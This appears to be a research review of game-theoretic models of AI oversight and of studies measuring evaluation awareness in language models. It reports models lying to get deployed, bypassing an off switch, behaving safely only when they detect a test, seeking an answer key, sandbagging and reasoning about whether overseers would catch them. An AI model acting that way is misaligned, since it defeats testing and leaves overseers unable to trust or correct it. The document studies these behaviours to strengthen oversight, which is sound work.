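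An ordinary MAID treats itself as common knowledge, so it cannot represent an AI that has the wrong diagram in mind. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore use a list of models, each of which combines a diagram with every agent's beliefs about which model on the list is right. Two models are enough here:

| If the true model is | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honesty | Capability |
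| Capability | Capability | Capability |

The list fixes every order of belief, as a list of types does. The first row is the actual situation, in which the human knows that the test is an honesty test and that the AI thinks it is a capability test. The second row shows what the AI thinks the human believes. In that row, both are certain that it is a capability test, so the AI believes this is common knowledge.

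These beliefs cannot come from a common prior. The AI gives the honesty model probability zero in both rows, so any prior that averages the AI's beliefs must give it zero too. Updating such a prior could never make the human certain of the honesty model. (A prior with all its weight on the capability model does satisfy the consistency equation in the paper, but it only fits the human's beliefs and does not generate them.)

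### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak

If the honesty test were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which the AI tells the truth and the human deploys it. If the capability test were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which the AI always reports "low" and the human deploys it after that report. The misunderstanding will probably lead a highly capable AI to report "low" and the human, who can see that this is false, to reject the AI, an outcome that is not an equilibrium in either diagram.

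Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists for any finite list of models in which agents remember their earlier observations and choices. In equilibrium, each agent's plan must be best according to that agent's own beliefs, but it can specify anything for situations the agent thinks impossible. The human is certain that this is not a capability test, so her equilibrium plan can be to toss a coin if it is one. The AI, which thinks it is a capability test, then has to expect the coin toss, even though it also thinks that she is rational and would do better to deploy.

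This makes the concept weaker than the paper's example suggests. If the human would ignore the AI's report in a capability test, the AI has nothing to gain or lose whatever it reports, so every way of reporting, including complete honesty, is part of some Nash equilibrium.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, the imagined capability tester must also choose well, and this rules out honest reporting. If reports were true, she would reject an AI that reported "high", so a highly capable AI would do better to report "low". But there is still an equilibrium in which the AI always reports "high". The tester learns nothing from a report that never varies, so she deploys the AI. She would reject it after an unexpected "low", because she would take that as a sign of high capability.

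### Solving the example from the bottom up

Foxabbott and colleagues prefer to stop the hierarchy at a finite depth and solve it from the bottom up, as in an interactive POMDP. The modeller fixes the other agents' behaviour at the bottom, finds the remaining agent's best response (working backwards if it has several decisions), and replaces the agent's beliefs one level up with that response. Repeating this *k* times solves a model of depth *k*.

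The example has depth 3 if the AI thinks that the human expects it to tell the truth:

1. The human whom the AI imagines is running a capability test and expects a true report. She gets 1 from deploying an AI that reports "low" and −5 from one that reports "high", so she deploys only after "low".
2. The AI expects this, so it always reports "low" and is sure that she will deploy it.
3. The real human foresees that the AI will always report "low". She can see its capability, so she deploys it only if the report is true.

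The real human therefore deploys the AI when its capability is low, which is 90% of the time, and rejects it otherwise. On average she gets 0.9 and the AI gets 0.8. The misunderstanding hurts both of them, because each would have got 1 if the AI had told the truth.

The third step does not need the human's beliefs about the AI. She sees both the capability and the report, so she would make the same choice whatever she expected. Higher-order beliefs affect this outcome only through the AI's choice.

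The procedure also needs some technical assumptions. Agents must be open-minded, meaning that they give positive probability to some model in which whatever they might actually observe is possible. If two actions are equally good, the modeller has to choose between them.

The most important assumption is the one at the bottom of the belief hierarchy. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that truthful reporting may be the default expectation, and that the AI may think the human does not see it as pursuing a goal. Strictly, their solution guarantees rationality only down to the bottom of the hierarchy, although they say it guarantees common knowledge of rationality. The AI thinks the human is rational, but also thinks she expects it to tell the truth when a lie would serve it better.

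### Varying the assumptions

The calculations below vary the example and do not come from Foxabbott and colleagues' paper.

The bottom assumption can be somewhat wrong without changing the answer. Suppose the imagined human expects a fraction *e* of reports to be false, whatever the AI's capability. She deploys the AI whenever she thinks the probability that it is highly capable is below 1/6.

| Expected share of false reports | The imagined human deploys after | The AI reports |
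|---|---|---|
| Below 36% | "Low" only | Always "low" |
| 36% to 64% | Either report | Anything |
| Above 64% | "High" only | Always "high" |

In the last row, the real human rejects every AI of low capability for lying, so she deploys only 10% of the time. Expecting an AI to lie that often would be odd, but the middle row is quite plausible, since it includes a human who expects random reports, the usual assumption about level 0.

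The AI is making two mistakes, one about what the human wants and one about what she can see. Correcting just one of them is enough to remove its reason to lie:

| What the AI thinks | Which report is better for a highly capable AI |
|---|---|
| She wants low capability and sees only the report | "Low" |
| She wants low capability and sees the capability itself | Neither, because she will reject it anyway |
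| She wants honesty and sees only the report | Neither, because she expects the truth and will deploy it anyway |
| She wants honesty and sees the capability itself | "High" |

An AI may also be unsure which test it faces. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the honesty test, and suppose the human knows which test it is. For every *q* strictly between 0 and 1, these beliefs can be derived from a common prior that gives the honesty test probability *q*. The human then learns which test it is, and the AI learns nothing more.

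A highly capable AI that reports "high" gets deployed only in an honesty test, so its expected payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. If it reports "low", it gets deployed only in a capability test, and its expected payoff is 1 − 2*q*. It therefore tells the truth only when *q* exceeds 1/2. If a modeller replaces the AI's certainty (*q* = 0) with near-certainty (*q* = 0.01) so that it has a common prior with the human, the prediction is still that the AI lies.

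The threshold rises if the human is worse at catching lies. If she detects a false report with probability *s* in an honesty test, the AI tells the truth only when *q* exceeds 1/(1 + *s*). With *s* = 1/2, the threshold is 2/3.

The model's depth can also matter, depending on how common high capability is. Suppose the AI assumes the imagined human reasons one step further and expects it to report "low" whatever its capability. If high capability has probability *h*, deploying after "low" is then worth (1 − *h*) − 5*h* = 1 − 6*h* to her. With *h* = 0.1 this is 0.4, so she still deploys and the AI still lies.

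With *h* = 0.2 it is −0.2, so she rejects the AI after "low". She never expects to see "high", so the modeller has to specify how she would interpret it. If she would believe it, she rejects the AI after either report. With this extra step of anticipation, only an honesty tester might deploy the AI, so an AI that gives the honesty test any positive probability should switch from a false report to a true one.

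The next step changes the prediction back. A capability tester who expects the truth deploys after "low", so a highly capable AI with *q* below 1/2 lies again. The prediction keeps alternating however deep the model goes. With *h* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.2, there is a Bayesian equilibrium in which a highly capable AI lies 80% of the time and a capability tester deploys after a quarter of the "low" reports.

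### Off-switch games

An overseer may also need to correct an AI after deployment. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to both, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows *U*.

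Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that *U* is 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Waiting has an expected value of 1.4, because a rational human stops the action when *U* is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

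If the human chooses wrongly with probability *ε*, waiting is worth 1.4 − 2.3*ε*, so it is better to wait than to act only if *ε* is below about 0.39. A robot that is certain *U* is 2 has no reason to risk a human error, so it acts at once for every positive *ε*. A robot decides using its own estimate of *ε*, so one that wrongly thinks the human errs 40% of the time will bypass a human who never makes a mistake.

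Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's initial belief about *U* equals the true prior and leave misspecified models to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave examples in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small verified module works correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI may not value learning what humans want, or may not be certain that deferring would teach it their actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, which is a reason not to make it as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety.

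The human in this game needs no beliefs about the robot, because she knows *U* and can simply choose. That changes in Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where each side knows something the other does not. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

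| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the human again allows it only on version 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. So an AI that shares the human's goals may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

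When the AI waits, the human can now infer that the code is new. Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, and their optimal plans come in pairs, each suited to the other. If the human instead believed that the AI waits when the code is old, she would allow new code on version 1.0 and block it on version 2.0. The average payoff would fall to −3/4 (a calculation not in the paper), so never running the code would have been better.

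Giving the human more information does not always make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI runs one kind of code without asking under the best plan. Some of these results hold even if the human ignores what the AI's waiting reveals. Garber and colleagues compare such a human to a level-1 player. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, there is always an optimal plan in which it waits. In the file example, this communication raises the average payoff to 2.

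*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how a robot learns what a human wants. The human sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. The robot updates a probability distribution over her utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that kept some uncertainty sometimes did.

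The robot's prior and the amount of noise in the human's choices are common knowledge in this game. Benavoli and colleagues write that a commonly known prior "is unlikely to hold in real-world applications". An AI that starts from a different prior can read the same message and be confidently wrong, and the human may not realise that it has misunderstood her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon concede in a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), that their guarantees can fail when the human and the AI have different beliefs about the world, as in Garber and colleagues' game. They propose that the AI rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task. The AI would still have to recognise that the human had given the instruction, but it would not have to trust her judgement before switching off,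 so a mistaken belief about her competence would do no harm.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a sequence of situations, in which the AI learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The AI defers because of those rewards rather than because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

| Model | What the AI is unsure or wrong about | What the model assumes about beliefs | When the AI avoids oversight |
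|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | What the human wants | The AI's belief matches the true prior | It is confident and doubts the human's judgement |
| Garber and colleagues | What the human has seen | The game is common knowledge | Acting alone makes better use of what each side knows |
| Benavoli and colleagues | What the human wants, which it learns from her choices | The prior and the noise are common knowledge | It is too certain and she makes mistakes |
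| Foxabbott and colleagues | Which test it faces and what the human sees | Each agent may have a different model, down to a chosen depth | It thinks that honesty would prevent its deployment |

Only the last of these models allows an AI to be certain of something false about its overseer. In the others, the AI is uncertain about its overseer, and if its prior is right, it never becomes certain of something false.

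### Strategic models of AI testing

Off-switch games usually give the AI the same goals as the human, but tests before deployment must also cover systems that may have other goals. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests may no longer predict how AI systems will behave after deployment if those systems understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They recommend using game theory to check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

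A system does not have to hold beliefs in any rich sense for this to apply. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Language models can go further and reason about what a test is for. In a transcript that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers because a high biology score would prevent its deployment, then decided that the test was probably about ethics and answered correctly. This shift is much like *q* rising above 1/2.

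Their main example is a coding assistant that may be misaligned, with probability 1/2. A misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code once deployed. The company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and, if it finds no insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. How reassuring a perfect score is depends on what the company assumes about a misaligned assistant:

| Assumption | Chance of passing | Insecure outputs if deployed | Probability of misalignment after passing |
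|---|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| It can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| It can never tell them apart | 37% | 10 | 27% |

(The last two probabilities of misalignment follow from Bayes' rule and are not in the paper.)

In the third row, the assistant has to use one rate *p* of insecure code everywhere. Its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and its gain after deployment is proportional to *p*, so its best rate is 1/1,001. This assumes it places no value on writing secure code. If it valued a secure output even a thousandth as much as an insecure one, its best rate would be zero, and it would pass every test and do no harm.

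Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant knows how many tests there are. The next table, which is not in the paper, shows what happens if it is wrong:

| Number of tests the assistant expects | Chance of passing the actual 1,000 | Insecure outputs if deployed | Average number overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 99 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column is also what the assistant is trying to maximise, so the company is worst off when the assistant is right about the tests, and any mistake helps the company. But in the honesty test, the AI's mistake hurt both sides, because both wanted an honest AI deployed. Whether an overseer should correct an AI's false beliefs about oversight therefore depends on how far their goals conflict. It might help to keep the number of tests vague if the assistant is misaligned, but neither side would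 benefit if the AI were unsure what the honesty test was for.

Most systems will recognise tests only some of the time. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees a sign that could occur only in real use, or only in a test. If signs of real use are common enough, the assistant behaves perfectly until it sees one, so it passes every test, however many are run. By the same method as before, this becomes its best plan once such signs appear in more than about one real use in 1,000, provided that no test contains a sign that it is a test. If signs of real use appear in one use in 100, the assistant writes about 100 insecure outputs, and the company has no chance of catching it beforehand.

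Realistic tests are one response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's rates of evaluation awareness in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. But realism does not help with harm that the evaluator cannot recognise. If the assistant can write insecure code that always looks secure, it can do so throughout testing.

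### What these models leave out

Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against trusting results from a model that does not match reality. For example, the version in which the AI cannot distinguish tests from real use implies that enough tests could reduce the harm to any level, but this is false if the AI has even one reliable sign of real use. They suggest adding the cost of testing, the evaluator's own payoffs and different kinds of harmful action. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models deliberate underperformance differently, by adapting a problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly and has to stop if its total reward falls too low.

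Some critics would wait for more evidence of scheming before building such models. Kovařík and colleagues reply that scheming might go unnoticed at first and that solutions take time to develop. Another objection is that no test will work on a far more capable system, so better tests would create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

Foxabbott and colleagues' example also leaves out whether a true report shows that the AI is honest. The human deploys an AI of low capability because its report is true. But she knows that such an AI would report "low" whether or not it was honest, so the report is no evidence of honesty. Suppose that half of all AIs always tell the truth and half always report "low", and that deploying one of the second kind gives her a payoff of −5 even when its report is true. After a true report of "low", she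 still thinks each kind equally likely, so her expected payoff from deploying is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and she should refuse. Only a highly capable AI can show that it is honest in this test. Her choice now depends on her beliefs about what the AI believes, which made no difference in the original example.

The example also keeps the AI's beliefs fixed during the test. A real system may notice clues about the test's purpose along the way, and the overseer may choose the test with those clues in mind. A modeller can add such clues to the diagrams, but must then specify what the AI would infer from each one and what the AI thinks the overseer expects it to infer.

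## Estimating what a trained model believes about its overseer

In the honesty test, the AI's report depended on *q*, the probability it gave to the human wanting honesty, and the modeller picked a value for *q*. A trained language model has no such number stored where an overseer could look it up, so an observer has to fit any belief about the overseer to the model's output or internal activity.

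Saying that a model believes it is being tested assumes little about minds, as with Volkswagen's emissions software. It can mean that the model's behaviour fits a high *q*, the probability it assigns to being tested, better than a low one. But the *q* that fits the model's written reasoning may differ from the *q* that fits its choices.

### Choices, statements and activations

An observer has to know a model's goals to infer its beliefs from its choices. If a highly capable AI wants to be deployed and tells the truth in the honesty test, its *q* must be at least 1/2. But an AI that values honesty for its own sake tells the truth at any *q*, so the observer can't infer anything about *q* from its report.

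Some choices make sense under only one belief about the overseer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 could not answer some benchmark questions by ordinary searching, worked out which benchmark it was being tested on, and looked for the answer key. It tried this on 18 of 1,266 problems and succeeded twice. A system that thought an ordinary user was asking would have had no reason to look for an answer key.

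Most published figures come from statements. A second model, the judge, reads the reasoning that the first model writes before answering and flags remarks such as "this appears to be a test". A remark like that is fairly direct evidence, but its absence shows little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate also depends on how researchers measure it:

- *Which text the judge reads.* *Value Leakage* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with the summaries of it. The judge found clear awareness in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries.
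- *How the judge scores it.* On a scale from 0 to 3, Heidari and colleagues' judge gave a positive score to about 3–6% of answers from fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open model. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave a positive score to 57–67% of the same answers, and most of those scores were near the top.
- *Which words count.* OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how o3, a reasoning model from 2025, came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive reading by hand.

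In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri measures how likely the model is, at the end of each sentence, to write a remark about being tested, instead of waiting for one to appear. Heidari and colleagues report that this method distinguishes tests from real use with 10 to 100 times fewer samples and works even before the model starts reasoning.

Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often build one by comparing activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". They usually measure its success by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random prompt from real use. Guessing scores 0.5. Heidari and colleagues found probes that scored above 0.7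 in all six open models they studied. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B also classify existing safety evaluations as tests. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses that information.

### When the measurements disagree

Heidari and colleagues compared the probes with the judge prompt by prompt and found that the correlation never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, it was lower than the correlation for a random direction. But when they steered models by pushing activations towards the "test" end of the probe's direction, most of those models mentioned tests more often. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it hardly predicts what the model writes without steering.

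Asking a model whether it was being tested can give a different answer from reading its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. However, asking afterwards may prompt a thought that the model did not have during the interaction.

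These percentages are not values of *q*, because a model that identifies 45.5% of tests might be nearly certain about those and not suspect the rest at all.

To get a label for each individual prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it took itself to be under evaluation, and to keep quiet about evaluation in its reasoning. They did this with documents about a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that behaves this way. The table compares the original model's remarks with the trained model's marker:

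| Prompts | Original model mentions being evaluated | Original model mentions a test question | Marker, told it is an X100 | Marker, also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment scenarios | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

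They then tried to predict the marker from activations with ten linear probes and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably. The methods may be poor, but the marker is also an imperfect label. It almost never appeared in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, even when the model was told outright that this was an evaluation.

For an earlier marker, Tim Hua and colleagues had trained models to add type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to Python code during evaluations. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* found that these models normally mention nearly all the awareness that the type hints reveal. They mentioned less of it when the prompt told them to answer immediately, without reasoning.

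*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar gap for dispositions instead of beliefs. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. As the harmful share rose, internal readings shifted steadily, but the answers barely changed until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. The belief an observer infers from a model's choices may therefore depend on whether the model was reasoning when it chose.

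### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of detection discussed here, gave 37 open models a set of conversations and asked which came from evaluations. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best scored an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions helped more than making it larger. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

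Much of this detection came from recognizing the prompt's format. When the researchers varied a prompt's layout (benchmark or casual) separately from its purpose (test or real use), the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. Models that were better at detecting tests changed their handling of harmful requests less when the researchers reworded the context (a correlation of −0.79).

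The rewording experiment also shows how hard it is to attribute a change in behaviour to a belief about testing. Adding "this is a real situation" to harmful requests reduced average compliance by 5.8 percentage points, and adding that a grader would assess the answer reduced it by 4.8 points. If models complied less because they thought they were in a test, the two additions should have had opposite effects.

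How often a model mentions being tested depends on its incentives as well as its beliefs. OpenAI gave o3 two versions of a question-answering task. In one version a high score would block its deployment, and in the other a low score would. During training, o3's mentions of evaluation increased only in the version where a high score would block deployment. o3 was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, so the difference must come from how much that fact mattered to its choice.

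A model can mention tests more often without changing how it acts. During training that rewarded capability and included no safety training, the share of o3's samples on alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of these tests, the model could falsify its answers to a survey about seeking power, and misaligned actions were about as common at the end of that training as at the start. In another, about falsifying logs, later training cut reasoning about oversight or rewards from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

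Some published scores combine recognising a test with adjusting the response to it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a metric that counts a model only if it does both. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 17% and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 80%. DeepSeek's low score is not evidence of poor detection, because its reasoning showed that it had recognised the test, but it did not consistently adjust its response.

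### Whether stated awareness changes behaviour

Models that mention a test tend to behave more safely. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), refusals were at 63.3% when the model had spontaneously mentioned evaluation and 36.3% when it had not. But a blatantly harmful request might cause both the remark and the refusal. To separate them, researchers have added remarks about evaluation to a model's reasoning, or taken them out, and their results conflict. The first three rows of the table follow the summaries by Heidari and colleagues and by OpenAI:

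| Study | Model | Outcome | Effect of stated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) | Open reasoning models | Behaviour on benchmarks | Small at most |
| Aranguri and Bloom (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Refusals on the FORTRESS safety benchmark | More refusals |
| Schoen and colleagues (2025) | o3 | Covert actions | Fewer covert actions |
| Feng and colleagues (2026) | QwQ-32B | Refusals on the SorryBench safety benchmark | Explains 4–10% of a fall in refusals |

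The first three studies all changed the written reasoning, so that can't explain why their results differ. They used different models and counted different things. The remarks may have mattered more for covert actions and refusals because a safety evaluator would obviously be looking for those, but nobody has run all three designs on one model to check.

The content of the remark also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks about a test of capabilities ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") from remarks about a test of safety. With Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher after remarks about capabilities. This is the same distinction as the earlier one between the capability test and the honesty test. Two models can be equally sure that they are being tested but act differently because they disagree about what the test rewards. A study that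 pools the two kinds of remark will make this difference harder to detect.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reconciliation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They located the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differs most when the model writes about being tested, and fixed as many as 30,000 of them at their usual level for other text. Remarks about being tested almost disappeared, and refusals fell. But the refusal rate also fell, from 56.5% to 46.4%, on questions where the model had made no such remarks before the intervention. Doing the same to random neurons lowered that rate only to 54.5%.

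They then divided up the total fall in refusals. About half came from a direct contribution of these neurons to refusing. Another 39–47% came from unstated awareness or other internal changes. Only 4–10% came from answers that had lost a remark, and the margin of error included zero. (This last share would be small in any case if few answers had contained a remark.)

Steering a model's activations can greatly change how often it refuses without showing that a belief about testing was responsible, because the same neurons also affect refusal directly. Editing only the text can have almost no effect even if the model's unstated recognition that it is being tested matters. Heidari and colleagues report that Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues found in 2026 that models fine-tuned on documents about how evaluations work score as safer without mentioning tests. So even if a model's remarks about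 testing have little effect on its behaviour, its beliefs about testing could still have a large one.

### Which order of belief the evidence concerns

Nearly all of this evidence is about first-order beliefs. These beliefs are about whether the model is being tested, who is running the test and what the test rewards. These are facts outside the model, and it can be wrong about each one separately. The evaluation organisation METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes inferred correctly that it was in an evaluation but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. This may not have been a real mistake, because the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety.

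Some of OpenAI's transcripts contain signs of second-order beliefs. In one, o3 was told not to use code. It considered whether anyone could find out if it did, decided that they would see the code it ran, and concluded that it had better comply. This is a belief about what an overseer would believe about the model's conduct. In another transcript, o3 speculated that a hidden evaluation might compare two sets of its answers. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often models reason this way.

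A model's answer to "Does the tester know that I can tell this is a test?" is a third-order belief, because it is a belief about the tester's belief about the model's own belief. The second-order question, whether the tester knows that this is a test, usually has an obvious answer. None of the experiments above measured the third-order belief. Kovařík and colleagues come closest with a remark on a single Claude 3.7 transcript, which they interpret as showing that the model recognised a test but did not seem to realise that anyone would read its reasoning.

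This gap matters for prediction because, in the capability test, one more step of anticipation reversed the AI's report when high capability was common. Kneeland's method for ring games suggests how to fill it. An experimenter could write two prompts that both tell a model it is being tested and differ only in whether the tester knows the model has been told. If the model behaves differently, it is taking into account what the tester believes about its beliefs. If it behaves the same, it may be ignoring the tester's belief or may see no reason to act on it. The tests of nested beliefs can't settle this, since they show whether a model can answer questions about such beliefs, not whether it considers them unprompted.

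### What people believe about a model's reasoning

Overseers also have beliefs about the model, and experiments with ordinary players suggest how these beliefs can go wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three. Their guesses averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the LLMs.

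Of the 11 people who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. The students who had shown the most strategic ability in other tasks were more likely to guess 0.

The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had both chosen 50. The students had greatly overestimated the models, but this did not hurt their results, because any guess below 50 would have won. A player who saw only that they had won would have no reason to revise their opinion of the models.

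Part of the drop from 29 to 23 may also come from practice, since everyone played against people first. In the three sessions where the students had already played other versions of the game, the difference was only 4.1 and was not statistically significant. The models are long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence about how people form such expectations than about what people expect now.

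### Whether training produces a common prior

Developers choose the sources a model learns from, which seems to favour a common prior. The training data can also include published descriptions of evaluations. Deckenbach's result shows that such documents can change how a model behaves in tests, and they might bring its beliefs about testing closer to those of the test designers.

But a developer can know the training data without knowing what beliefs result from it. Olmo 3 is a good case because its developers have released checkpoints from every stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) found that remarks about evaluation were rare after pretraining (about 1%), rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply when it learned from preferences between answers, and rose again under reinforcement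 learning. Feng and colleagues instead found similar rates after the imitation and preference stages. Heidari and colleagues' rates for the larger Olmo model were 3.4%, 3.8% and 6.1% after the last three stages, and their rates for the smaller one hardly changed. The studies used different prompts and judges. If researchers with access to every checkpoint can't agree on whether a training stage raised or lowered stated awareness, a developer probably can't deduce the underlying belief from the training recipe.

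Training may also give a model the wrong idea of how common tests are. Suppose a feature appears in 80% of tests and 5% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations are equally common, a prompt with this feature is a test with probability 0.94. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the probability is under 0.02. A grader scores every attempt during reinforcement learning, but tests may be rare after deployment. A model that still expected tests to be as common as in training would suspect them too often, and the overseer, who knows the real proportion, would not share its prior. This error does not affect AUROC, which measures only how well a model or probe ranks prompts and does not depend on the proportion of tests.

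Publishing a test can even widen the gap at higher orders, because the model may learn from the description how the test works while the overseer does not know whether the description was in the training data or what the model took from it. Nobody sees a model learn from a document, so publication does not create common knowledge the way the father's announcement does in the muddy children puzzle, where the children see each other hear it.

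A single conversation can hardly refute a common prior, since any *q* strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with a common prior, but evidence from many conversations could. An overseer could ask a model for the probability that each conversation is a test, then compare the answers with the true share of tests among the conversations the model faces. The existing figures for real use measure only how often models remark on things like oversight or evaluation. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight or rewards in about 0.03% of the model's turns. Donnelly and colleagues' judge found that the original Qwen model mentioned being evaluated in 9.5% of WildChat conversations, though some of those may come from users who really were testing a chatbot.
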